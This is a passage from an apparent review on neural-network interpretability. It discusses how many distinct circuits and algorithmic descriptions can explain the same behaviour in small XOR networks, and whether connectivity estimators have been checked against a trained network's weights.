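Even with exact weights and unlimited interventions, there may be no single answer to which connections produce a behavior. Suppose units P and Q always have the same activation, 0 or 1, and an output unit fires if their sum exceeds 0.5. Either unit alone is enough to produce the behavior, so ablating just one changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

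Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit (a subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output) by running it without the rest of the network.

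Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be described in about 536 ways as a combination of simple logical operations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for units whose activations matched the intermediate steps. They required that interventions on the units have the same effect as interventions on the algorithm. This test still left 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

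Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

This differs from the ambiguity in fitted recurrent models, where many weight matrices could produce the same activity, because here the weights are known and the explanations differ. The tests are somewhat permissive, since a circuit that works alone may not be what the full network relies on. These networks are also tiny, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model's behavior would have. But Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would need to show why the problem should disappear in larger models.

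Several circuits can be equally useful if they only have to predict what an intervention will do. But finding one circuit that works isn't enough to support a claim that the model reached an answer by one route and not another.

### Has anyone scored correlation against a trained network's weights?

The obvious test is to train a network, apply the connectivity estimators used on neurons to its activations, and compare the inferred connections with its weights. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with correlation or Granger causality, although a wider search might find one.

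The closest work does not test whether a trained network's weights can be recovered from its activity. Simeon compared estimates with known weights, but in simulated recurrent circuits. When a third of the units were measured at a time, a refinement inspired by Granger causality reduced the error from 0.592 to 0.307. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) uses trained networks to infer which variables in a data set influence one another, not to recover the networks' own weights. One of its tests uses a simulated system of 20 variables with known connections.

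The error rates from simulated neurons don't apply to language models, even as rough estimates, because neurons send spikes, have their own noise and share broad changes in activity, while a language model's activations follow exactly from its input.

A proper test would need to score estimates separately against the weights and against the effects of ablating each unit on ordinary inputs. In the six-unit network, an estimate of no link from A to G would be wrong about the weights but right about the effects of ablation.
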